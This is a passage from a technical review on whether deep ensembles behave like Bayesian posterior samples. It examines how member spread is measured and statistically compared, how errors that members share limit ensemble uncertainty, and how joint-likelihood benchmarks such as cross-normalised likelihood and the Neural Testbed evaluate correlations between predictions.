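Good performance also does not show that an ensemble resembles a posterior. The usual training losses are convex in the predicted probabilities, so the loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average loss of the members, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* points out. This holds for any collection of networks, whether or not they were sampled from a posterior.

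Each trained network in an ensemble is a single point in the posterior, which also contains the many weight settings around it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether an ensemble improves when it also covers these nearby settings. They trained 30 networks for each of several tasks: classifying images, judging the sentiment of sentences and predicting a property of molecules. They fitted an approximate local posterior around each network, using three techniques, and then combined networks into ensembles of up to 20.

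Local structure clearly helped single networks. Ensembles of two benefited less, and with 10 or 20 members the plain ensembles generally scored better on test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers ranked five methods by the log-probability of the true answers, with 1 the best rank. The average rank of plain networks improved from 4.6 for one network to 2.2 for ensembles of 20. The average rank of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during extra training, worsened from 1.4 to 3.1.

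Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference, and when they learned the weight of each ensemble member from the data, the weights were almost exactly equal. Shrinking the local distributions towards single points improved the score in all but one of the cases they tried. The ensembles with local distributions were still slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but they performed somewhat worse on familiar ones.

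The experiment cannot show that large ensembles do better by being less Bayesian. It has no reference posterior, so we can't tell whether adding the local distributions moved an ensemble's predictions closer to the true posterior's or further away. Two of the three techniques assume a Gaussian shape, and two vary only the last layer. The researchers also tuned each local distribution for a single network, and combining networks that are each well calibrated can make the ensemble underconfident.

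Better sampling gives a different result, at least in small networks. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) started a 60,000-step sampling chain from each trained network in an ensemble. Using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, the sampled ensemble had smaller errors than the plain ensemble and gave the true values a higher log-probability on all six regression datasets. The gain varied much more in classification. On ionosphere, a small radar dataset, both ensembles were right 95.8% of the time, but sampling raised the average log-probability of the correct class from −0.309 to −0.167. A single chain scored −0.168, so nearly all of that gain came from sampling around one network. On film reviews, with a model of about 68,000 weights, the two ensembles performed almost equally.

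These results also concern performance, and the sampling only approximates the posterior. Sommer and colleagues omit the accept-or-reject step and use small step sizes to keep the error this causes low. Every chain contributes the same number of samples, so if chains rarely leave the basin where they start, each basin's share of the samples depends on how many chains training placed there. That share may differ from the basin's share of the posterior.

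In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) ran up to 10,000 chains and collected 10 million samples from small networks. In their tests on a regression task and an image task, the predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, which they interpret as a sign that sampling the posterior approximately is feasible. This is encouraging for the averaged prediction on those test inputs, but the score would level off in much the same way whether the later chains repeated functions already found or kept finding new ones. Averages settle quickly even when their components are very different. If the chains' predictions at an input vary independently around a common mean with variance $v$, the average of 20 chains has variance $v/20$, and adding more chains can remove only that remaining twentieth.

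## Comparing the spread of members at each input

An average over 20 chains or 50 networks shows little about how much the individual members disagree, so comparing their disagreement requires keeping their outputs separate. At a single input, a five-member ensemble gives five numbers, or five lists of class probabilities, while a posterior sampler may give hundreds. Two methods match at that input if both sets of outputs come from the same distribution. A handful of members can give a useful average but is usually far too few to establish such a match.

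### Measuring disagreement at one input

The usual measure of spread in regression is the variance of the members' predicted means, which is the epistemic part of the total variance. Its formula divides by the number of members, $M$, and takes deviations from the members' own average, around which they vary less than around the true mean. The result is on average $(M-1)/M$ times the variance of the distribution that the members come from. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo multiply by $M/(M-1)$ in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) to put ensembles of different sizes on the same scale. Without this correction, five members would on average appear to have 20% less variance than 720 independent samples from the same distribution.

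In classification, one can add up the variances of the class probabilities. Another common measure is the mutual information between the outcome and the member. Suppose someone picks a member at random, draws an outcome from its prediction and reveals only the outcome. Mutual information measures how much this outcome reveals about which member it came from. If $p_m(k)$ is member $m$'s probability for class $k$ and $\bar p(k)$ is the average over members, then

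$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_k p_m(k)\log_2\frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The middle expression is the entropy difference that gave 0.53 bits for the two members who were 90% sure of a cat and 90% sure of a dog.

Variance and mutual information can rank inputs differently. Here are two photographs, each with predictions from two members:

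| Photograph | Members' probabilities of "cat" | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.12 bits |
| B | 0 and 0.36 | 0.032 | 0.21 bits |

Photograph B has the smaller variance but the larger mutual information, because one member gives "cat" a probability of zero, so the outcome "cat" could only have come from the other. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* found on 14 benchmarks that the choice of measure substantially changed the results, even for the same members. Anyone who claims that two methods have equal spread should therefore say which measure they used.

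### Comparing the whole set of outputs

Two methods' outputs at an input can have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions. Suppose one method's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, which has a single peak at zero. Half of the other method's outputs come from a Gaussian centred on $-0.9$ and half from one centred on $0.9$, each with variance 0.19, so their distribution has two peaks. Its mean is also 0, and its variance is also $0.19 + 0.9^2 = 1$.

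| | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Members within 0.25 of zero | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| Members more than 2 from zero | 4.6% | 0.6% |

If outputs beyond 2 in either direction mean danger, the single-peaked method gives danger about eight times the probability that the other does.

Two standard distances take the shape into account. Both use the cumulative share $F(t)$, the fraction of a method's outputs that are at most $t$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two methods' cumulative shares at any $t$. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two methods' curves of $F(t)$. For two samples of equal size, it equals the average absolute difference between outputs paired in sorted order.

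If an ensemble's five members predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at an input, and five posterior samples predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.2, because all of the ensemble's predictions but only 80% of the posterior's are at most 5. The Wasserstein distance is $(10 - 5)/5 = 1$, the average gap between the two sets when both are sorted. Replacing the 10 with 100 raises the Wasserstein distance to 19 but leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance at 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the output, which makes it easier to judge whether a difference matters in practice.

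The one-peaked and two-peaked distributions are about 0.10 apart in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and 0.20 apart in Wasserstein distance. Samples of 50 are too small to show this difference reliably, because two samples of 50 from the *same* standard normal are typically about 0.17 and 0.26 apart by chance. With 50 outputs from each method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level requires a gap of about 0.27. A gap of 0.10 would reach the threshold with roughly 350 outputs from each. A test designed to count peaks could detect the difference with fewer outputs.

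With five members from each method, this test can rarely detect a difference in spread. If the distributions are the same, all 252 ways of interleaving the two sets of outputs are equally likely. Only complete separation, with every output of one method above every output of the other, is rare enough to count as significant, since it occurs in 2 of the 252. If both methods are centred on zero but one has a thousand times the spread of the other, complete separation requires all five of the widely spread outputs to fall on the same side of zero. That happens about one time in 16, so the test would miss the difference about 94% of the time.

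### How many members a comparison needs

Tests aimed directly at the standard deviation do better, but they too need many members. For $M$ independent Gaussian outputs, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so its relative error is about half as large:

$$\frac{\text{standard error of } s}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}$$

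Here $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation and $s$ is the estimate.

| Members | Relative standard error | 95% interval for $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | $0.60s$ to $2.87s$ |
| 10 | 24% | $0.69s$ to $1.83s$ |
| 50 | 10% | $0.84s$ to $1.25s$ |
| 100 | 7% | $0.88s$ to $1.16s$ |

Five members whose outputs have a standard deviation of 1 are thus compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 2.9. A very large reference sample does not help much, because the error in the ratio of two standard deviations comes mostly from the smaller sample. The outputs may also be non-Gaussian, and occasional extreme values would make the estimates less precise than the table suggests.

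The standard test for equal variances compares the ratio of the two estimated variances with a threshold. With five members from each method, the larger estimate has to be 9.6 times the smaller for a significant result. If one method's true standard deviation is double the other's, the test detects this only about 21% of the time. With 50 members from each, it detects a doubling more than 99% of the time, but a 20% difference in standard deviation only about a quarter of the time.

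### Testing for a match

A non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods have the same spread. These tests assume equality and look for evidence against it, so a result can be non-significant simply because there were too few members. When one standard deviation is double the other, a researcher with five members per method will fail to find a significant difference about four times in five. If a non-significant result counted as proof of equality, researchers could make that conclusion more likely by training fewer networks.

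Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained 100 image classifiers with the same architecture and recorded the probability each gave to the correct class on CIFAR-10 test images. They then compared the distributions of these probabilities for all 4,950 pairs of networks, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Almost all the p-values were above 0.05, which they took as evidence that the distributions are the same. They used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images because large samples can make trivial differences significant, but this raised the gap needed for significance from about 0.02 to about 0.06. The test also assumes independent samples, and every network saw the same images, which makes high p-values more likely. Their Wasserstein distances are better evidence because they measure the size of the differences, which was at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

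Even so, these histograms are taken over many images, so they can match even when the spreads at individual images differ. Like the entropy histograms discussed earlier, they do not show which image has which value, and Wang and Wang found that the networks' predictions for individual images varied considerably.

In an equivalence test, we choose in advance the largest difference we would accept, assume that the true difference is at least that large, and look for evidence against this assumption. Suppose we accept a ratio of standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.25. We conclude that the two methods' spreads are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies inside this range. With five members from each method, the interval runs from 0.40 to 2.53 even when the estimated standard deviations are exactly equal, so the test cannot establish equivalence. Even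 in this best case, passing the test requires nearly 60 members from each method. An 80% chance of passing when the true spreads are equal requires about 170 from each.

The tolerance should depend on the intended use. If a system refers a case to a human whenever the standard deviation exceeds some limit, the acceptable difference depends on how many cases would cross that limit.

### Many inputs, few members

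A large test set may not make up for a small number of members, because the errors in the estimated spread at different inputs can be closely related. Suppose every member is a line through the origin, $f(x) = wx$, so its output at any input depends only on its slope $w$. If the slopes of five members happen to have a standard deviation 35% below the true one, the estimated spread will be 35% too low at every input. Evaluating these members at 1,000 inputs gives 5,000 outputs, but comparing the spread at all 1,000 inputs provides no more information than comparing it at one.

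At the opposite extreme, the scatter from the earlier example has independent values at different inputs, so pooling 1,000 inputs would reduce the standard error from 35% to about 1%. If two methods have the same distribution and we run a 5% test at each of 1,000 inputs, the scatter gives about 50 false alarms, while the lines give 1,000 false alarms 5% of the time and none otherwise.

Trained networks lie somewhere between these extremes. The number of independent comparisons the test set provides depends on how the members' outputs vary together across inputs, which comparisons at single inputs don't measure.

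The solution is to treat each member as the unit of data, for instance by resampling whole members, with all their outputs, to calculate confidence intervals. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) resampled whole runs of a simulated robot for a similar reason, because successive steps in a run are not independent. One can also shuffle the labels "ensemble" and "posterior" among whole members and count how often a random relabelling gives a difference at least as large as the real one. With three members from each method, there are only 20 relabellings, and swapping the two labels gives the same difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%, however many inputs the test includes.

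### The limit on disagreement

A small ensemble also cannot express unlimited disagreement. The average $\bar p(k)$ includes member $m$'s own contribution, so it is at least $p_m(k)/M$. The ratio $p_m(k)/\bar p(k)$ in the formula for mutual information can then never exceed $M$, and its logarithm can never exceed $\log M$. Averaging over classes and members leaves the same limit:

$$I \le \log_2 M$$

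Five members can disagree by at most 2.32 bits, which happens when each is certain of a different class. The number of classes also limits disagreement, to 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand.

Suppose each member of a posterior is certain of one of ten classes, and all ten are equally common. The posterior's mutual information is then 3.32 bits. Five random draws from it would have a mutual information of only 1.95 bits on average, partly because some draws pick the same class. Multiplying by $5/4$, the correction for small ensembles, gives 2.43 bits, which is still much too low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues justify that correction for mutual information only when the members' predictions are close together. Comparing equal numbers of members is safer, for example by drawing five posterior samples at a time.

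Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derive the limit from bounds on the entropy of the averaged prediction and argue that disagreement can saturate, so that mild and severe changes in the data look alike. They tested five CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. The $\log M$ limit can explain this only at inputs where disagreement comes close to 2.32 bits. They also give an explanation that does not depend on the limit. The members may all be confident and wrong in the same way, and disagreement cannot reveal a possibility that no member represents.

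### What the spread reflects

Even when an ensemble has enough members to estimate the spread well, the spread may not reflect a lack of data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. It split each ensemble's uncertainty into the variance between members and the average uncertainty of the individual members' predictions. As others had found, the variance was higher on images from a different source than the training images. But among images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar sources.

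The variance rose on unfamiliar data, but hardly more than one would expect from the members' own uncertainty, which a single network can also express. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike the ensembles, gives more variance on unfamiliar data even at the same level of noise. They concluded that one should not interpret ensemble members as true posterior samples.

They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, on both CIFAR-10 and a newly collected test set. Their improvements over one small network were also correlated across images, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. For the Brier score, the gain from averaging the members instead of using one at random equals the variance between them. Where that variance is high, a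 larger network therefore also tends to improve on the small one.

This result undermines the idea that the benefits of ensembles require diverse members, but it does not show whether the spread is correct. The wide network gives a single prediction at each input, with no spread, so it can replace the ensemble's average but not its distribution over functions.

Later theory supports the link with network size. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models, in which the hidden units stay at random settings and training changes only the output weights, starting from zero. They proved that if each model has more features than there are training points, averaging infinitely many of them gives the same function as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared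 difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's prediction.

If the features are Gaussian, this variance is proportional to a Gaussian process's posterior variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}$$

Here $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance, $D$ the number of features, $N$ the number of training points and $\lVert h \rVert$ a measure of the size of the infinitely wide model's function. Even in this favourable case, the ensemble's variance matches the posterior variance only in its pattern across inputs. When there are many more features than training points, doubling the number of features roughly halves the ensemble's variance but does not change the posterior variance. With ReLU features, which are not Gaussian, the pattern also differed substantially.

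The variance vanishes here as width increases because the output weights start at zero. In the wide networks discussed earlier, the random starting function adds variance that remains in the infinite-width limit. Kirsch (2024) overlooks this difference in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* by claiming that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from any random start.

In Kirsch's experiments, disagreement shrank as finite networks got wider. Ensembles of ten wider networks trained on handwritten digits had lower mutual information than ensembles of narrower ones, with similar accuracy. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many smaller networks within it. Ten sub-networks extracted from a single wide network disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The wider networks were also slightly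 better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, so lower disagreement did not always make mutual information less useful.

In another experiment, Kirsch divided the same 24 networks into groups and treated each group's average as one member. The grouping does not affect the overall average, but disagreement between the groups fell greatly as the groups got larger. The average of 12 independent members has only a twelfth of the variance of a single member.

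Wang and Wang argue that ensembling and widening improve predictions in different ways. If the average variance between members is $v$, the expected Brier score of $M$ members is the score of an infinite ensemble plus $v/M$. Adding members reduces only $v/M$, whereas widening the network changes what each member predicts. Their argument is compatible with the correlation Abe and colleagues found, since two different mechanisms can help on the same images.

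Spread also depends on which sources of randomness vary between members. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that members trained on the same dataset are not independent if that dataset is treated as random, so an unrepresentative dataset can cause errors in all of them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to training randomness from the uncertainty due to data sampling by varying the random seed and the sampled data. In its experiments, ensemble spread had a correlation of about 0.95 with the uncertainty due to training randomness and was about 90% as large. Ensemble spread omits the variation that would come from collecting a different dataset, although that was the smaller part in these experiments.

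### Errors that members share

Each member's error can be split into a shared part $s$ and an individual part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spread estimates $\sigma$ and does not depend on $s$. If $s = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, five members will typically lie within a few units of each other and all be wrong by about 10. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that closely correlated members can produce this result, a narrow uncertainty estimate around a wrong prediction.

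Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the sizes of both parts for language models, using the loss on the next token. They measured spread as the improvement in this loss from combining the members. In the families of public models they studied, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the spread by about 24–37% and the remaining avoidable loss, which includes errors common to all members, by about 42–53%. Spread therefore makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss in larger models. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much of the loss no model could avoid.

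How much ensemble members disagree depends partly on their architecture. Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as points on a road network, by repeatedly passing information between neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained standard ensembles of these networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed. In classification, ensembling raised the likelihood of the true labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. Averaging the members' weights generally gave a worse network than a single member, so the members probably had quite different weights despite computing nearly the same function.

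Their explanation is that passing information between neighbours makes neighbouring predictions similar. Members that all fit the labelled points can then drift apart only slowly as one moves away from those points. The "energy" of a prediction is the sum of squared differences between neighbours. Vieira and colleagues prove that if members fit the labels exactly, the variance summed over all points is at most

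$$\frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ bounds the members' average energy, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is small when some points are poorly connected to labelled ones. Take three points in a row, with the outer two labelled 0 and 2. If the middle prediction is $m$, the energy is $m^2 + (2-m)^2$, which has a minimum of 2 at $m = 1$, and $\lambda$ is 2. Members with an average energy of 2.5 can therefore have a variance of at most 0.25 at the middle point.

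Low spread is not an error if the data really do determine the function. On a road-traffic dataset, however, the ensemble was clearly overconfident:

| Method | Typical error in speed | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 13.4 | 1.32 |
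| Gaussian process on the graph | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble and the Bayesian network had almost the same typical error but very different likelihoods, which shows that models with similarly accurate point predictions can differ in how well they estimate uncertainty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of member spread, because the likelihood also depends on the predicted noise, and the Bayesian network was smaller and used variational inference.

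### Members from one pretrained model

Training large models separately is expensive, so researchers often start every member from the same pretrained network and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), such members tend to settle in the same basin of the loss, which limits their variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect by training several copies of a partly trained language model on different orderings of the data. Copies that shared more of their training disagreed less, and the reduction in spread followed a power law. By contrast, when members are pretrained separately, one source of randomness can provide most of the benefit of ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found this when varying only the initial weights or only the order of the data.

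Reward models are networks that predict how much people would like a text. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a typical ensemble, in which each member starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, receives a new random final layer and trains on a differently weighted sample of the data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested what happens when one reward model picks the best of several outputs. Other reward models from the same pretrained network also overrated the chosen output, while models from different pretraining runs gave it lower scores. Agreement among models from the same pretrained network was therefore partly due to a shared error.

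Some ensembles share even more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen language model and have separate final layers, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. All ten use the same features, so none can correct an error in them. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, shows little disagreement between members and performs nearly the same as a single network. Adding more members of the same kind may not help. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five differently configured heads on a language model gave a better signal than fifteen identical ones.

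Khan and Šiljak found a case in which ensemble members disagreed less when their errors were larger. They trained three networks on top of one frozen image encoder to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its previous level. A change in lighting, which left the physics unchanged, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks did not use information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so their disagreement could not reflect uncertainty about the floor. Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied random starts would not fix this, because every member would still fail to use the same evidence.

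Shared features also affect comparisons with Bayesian methods. Suppose one method puts a posterior over the final layer of a frozen model, and another trains an ensemble of final layers on the same model. Their spreads might agree at every input, even in an equivalence test with hundreds of members. But both methods would give zero probability to every function that needs different features, so the match would provide no evidence about the posterior over all the network's weights.

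## Comparing predictions at several inputs together

Two methods can give the same average and spread of predictions at every input but differ in how a function's values at different inputs vary together. To detect this difference, a researcher has to keep each ensemble member's outputs at several inputs as one list and compare the lists from the two methods. Tests of this kind differ in which inputs they use and how they reduce the lists to a number, which explains much of the apparent conflict between published results.

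### Correlations between function values

The simplest joint quantity is the correlation between the members' outputs at two inputs. With $M$ members, an average output $\bar f(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ across members, it is

$$\hat\rho(x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)\bigl(f_m(x') - \bar f(x')\bigr)}{s(x)\,s(x')}$$

This number separates the waves, the constants and the scatter, which no single-input test could tell apart.

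Estimating a correlation accurately takes many members. If the true correlation is zero, the standard error with $M$ members is about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 0.5 for five members and 0.1 for 100. A five-member ensemble will therefore often show a correlation of 0.5 or more between unrelated outputs. Correlations also don't measure the size of the spread, and they would not change if every member were a hundred times further from the average. Finally, they describe only pairs of outputs, which may not be enough, as the example with three signs showed.

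Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, examined how well regression models estimate these correlations. They first used artificial data from a known Gaussian process, for which one can calculate the true posterior correlations. Their score, the metacorrelation, is the correlation between a model's estimates and the true values over many pairs of inputs. A model can have a perfect metacorrelation of 1 even when its estimates are far off, for example if it estimates 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 for three pairs whose true correlations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

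### Cross-normalised likelihood

The true correlations are unknown for real data, so one alternative is to score a model by its joint log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density it gives to the measured values at several inputs together. Wang and colleagues found that this score depended almost entirely on how good the predictions were at single inputs. They also point out that randomly chosen inputs usually lie far apart, so the function's values there are nearly uncorrelated.

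For Gaussians, getting the standard deviations wrong can lower the joint score much more than ignoring a correlation. If two values have a correlation of 0.3, a model that treats them as independent loses 0.047 in average log-likelihood. A model whose standard deviations are half the right size loses 0.81 at each input, or about 1.6 for the pair. Ignoring the correlation causes a comparable loss only when the true correlation is high, such as 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9.

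The cross-normalised log-likelihood deals with both problems. It replaces the means and standard deviations of every model with those of one reference model, and keeps only the model's own correlations. For measured values $y$ at a batch of inputs, the score is

$$\log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y \mid \mu_{\text{ref}},\; D_{\text{ref}}\, C\, D_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference's means, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a diagonal matrix of its standard deviations, and $C$ is the correlation matrix of the model under test. The reference also chooses the inputs. For each test point, it picks the points whose values it considers most strongly correlated, in batches of five.

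If both measurements in a batch of two lie one reference standard deviation above the reference mean, a model with a correlation of 0.9 scores $-1.53$ and a model with zero correlation scores $-2.84$. If one measurement instead lies one standard deviation below the mean, the first model's score falls to $-11.01$, while the second model's is still $-2.84$. The strong correlation therefore raises the score by about 1.3 when the measurements deviate in the same direction, but lowers it by about 8.2 when they deviate in opposite directions.

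The result could depend on which model is the reference, so each model serves as the reference in turn, and the scores are averages over all the references. Wang and colleagues proved that if the reference's predictions at single inputs are nearly right, a higher expected score means a correlation matrix closer to the true one. On the artificial data, the score agreed well with the metacorrelation.

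By design, the cross-normalised score cannot detect a spread that is too wide or too narrow. It also uses a Gaussian formula, so it misses any dependence that correlations do not capture. Like any likelihood, it compares a model with data rather than with another model, so two methods with different correlations can get the same score.

### Eight datasets and an active-learning check

Wang and colleagues applied the score to seven methods on eight standard regression datasets, with ten runs on each. The ensemble had 100 networks, and HMC supplied 1,000 samples from ten chains. They ranked the methods from 0 (best) to 6 (worst) and averaged the ranks.

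They also checked whether good correlations help in practice, using active learning, in which a model chooses the points that someone should label next. In the transductive version, the test inputs are known in advance, and the model looks for measurements that will be informative about the function's values there. For Gaussian predictions, a measurement at $x$ gives this much information about the value at a test input $u$:

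$$-\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \rho(x,u)^2\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the member spread at $x$ and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The researchers extended this criterion to batches so that a model would not select several measurements that give the same information. To isolate the effect of point selection, they let each method select its own points but used the same separate model to make the final predictions for every method.

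On the artificial data, models with better metacorrelations chose more useful points. The correlation between the metacorrelation and the log-likelihood on test data after one round was 0.762. When models used an older criterion, based only on the variance at each candidate point, those with more accurate variances did not choose better points. That criterion tends to favor points at the edges of the input space, whether or not measurements there help with the test inputs.

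On the real datasets, each model started with 20% of the data and added 1% per round until it had 30%. The average ranks were:

| Method | Correlations | Active learning, prediction error | Active learning, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.82 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 1.91 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Variational inference on functions | 2.28 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
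| Variational inference, correlated weights | 3.88 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 4.36 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Dropout | 4.73 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Dropout had good likelihoods at single inputs but came last on correlations between inputs. The ensemble's average rank of 1.91 is close to HMC's 1.82, but this doesn't mean their correlations are similar. HMC was clearly ahead on Boston house prices (0.93 against 2.21), and the ensemble was ahead on yacht resistance (1.77 against 2.63). Averaging ranks over datasets hides these differences, and ranks don't show how far apart two methods are.

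In active learning, the ensemble performed much worse than HMC, and its prediction error was slightly higher than dropout's. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the information from a measurement depends on the ratio of spread to noise as well as on the correlation. A method with good correlations can therefore still choose measurements poorly if its spread is the wrong size. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

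### Scoring ten outcomes together

For classification, the natural joint score is the log-likelihood of several labels at once, with the members' probabilities multiplied before averaging. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues used it on problems whose true answer they knew. They generated each problem by drawing a random network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two classes. They varied the amount of label noise and gave each method between one and 1,000 training points. The test then draws $\tau$ inputs at random, draws a label for each from the true network, and records

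$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the labels under the true network}}{\text{probability of the labels under the method}}$$

The loss is the average of this quantity over many batches and problems, and lower is better.

For $\tau$ above 1, the joint loss measures how well a method would learn from new labels without retraining. The joint probability is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. An ensemble conditions on earlier labels by giving more weight to the members that predicted them well. If one of two equally weighted members gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 at both of two inputs and the other gives it 0.1 at both, the averaged prediction at each input is 0.5. After a label of class 1 at the first input, the first member has 90% of the weight, and the prediction at the second input rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If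 all members are alike, reweighting them does not change the prediction.

The extreme case is the one-way coin, which always lands on the same side. A method that always predicts 50% loses one bit on every flip, or ten bits over ten flips, while a method with one member that predicts heads and one that predicts tails loses one bit on the first flip and nothing afterwards.

These are the testbed's results:

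| Method | Accuracy | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

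A hypermodel is a network that maps a random vector to the weights of another network, so each vector produces a new ensemble member. Prior functions are random networks that form part of the ensemble members and stay fixed during training.

The methods perform almost identically when predicting one label. When predicting ten labels together, the plain ensemble does no better than a single network, which has no members to reweight, while adding prior functions cuts the loss by a quarter. Plots of individual members support this reading. The plain ensemble's members have similar boundaries between the classes, while the members with prior functions have varied ones, even though the two ensembles' averaged predictions are largely the same.

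This advantage may be smaller in other settings. Osband and colleagues drew the prior functions from the same distribution as the true networks, which gave this ensemble information that one would lack on a real problem. The gain also came from the smallest training sets. With two-dimensional inputs, 100 points determine the function fairly well, and the two ensembles scored about the same. However, the researchers tuned every method on a mixture of the one-label and ten-label losses. This makes the plain ensemble's result harder to attribute to poor tuning, since the tuning could have chosen settings that kept its members different from one another.

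### Why ensembles do well in one study and poorly in the other

Wang and colleagues rank the ensemble next to HMC, but on the testbed it scores level with a single network. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' cross-normalised likelihood depends only on the pattern of correlations, whereas the testbed's joint loss also depends on the size of each model's spread.

Suppose an ensemble has exactly the right correlations between inputs, but its members lie a hundred times closer to their average than posterior samples do. Its cross-normalised score would be perfect if the reference were good. In the testbed, reweighting such similar members would hardly change any prediction, so the ensemble would score like a single network. The testbed's plots show similar class boundaries, as one would expect from such an ensemble. Weight decay, which the testbed's ensembles used, can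 also shrink the spread among members, as it did in the two-weight model.

Other differences between the studies may contribute. One used regression and inputs chosen for their high correlations, while the other used classification and random inputs. They also compared ensembles with different sets of methods. A method can rank second of seven without being good if several of the others are poor, and the testbed's dropout and variational inference were also no better than a single network. Neither study scored the same ensemble both ways, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

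The studies also disagree about how much joint likelihood adds to the scores at single inputs. Wang and colleagues concluded that it adds little. Osband and colleagues replied that it can add a great deal, and the ten-label column above is their evidence. Each conclusion holds for the inputs used in that study. Ten random points in a plane often include some that lie close together, while five random rows from a dataset with many variables seldom do.

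### Why random inputs miss the difference

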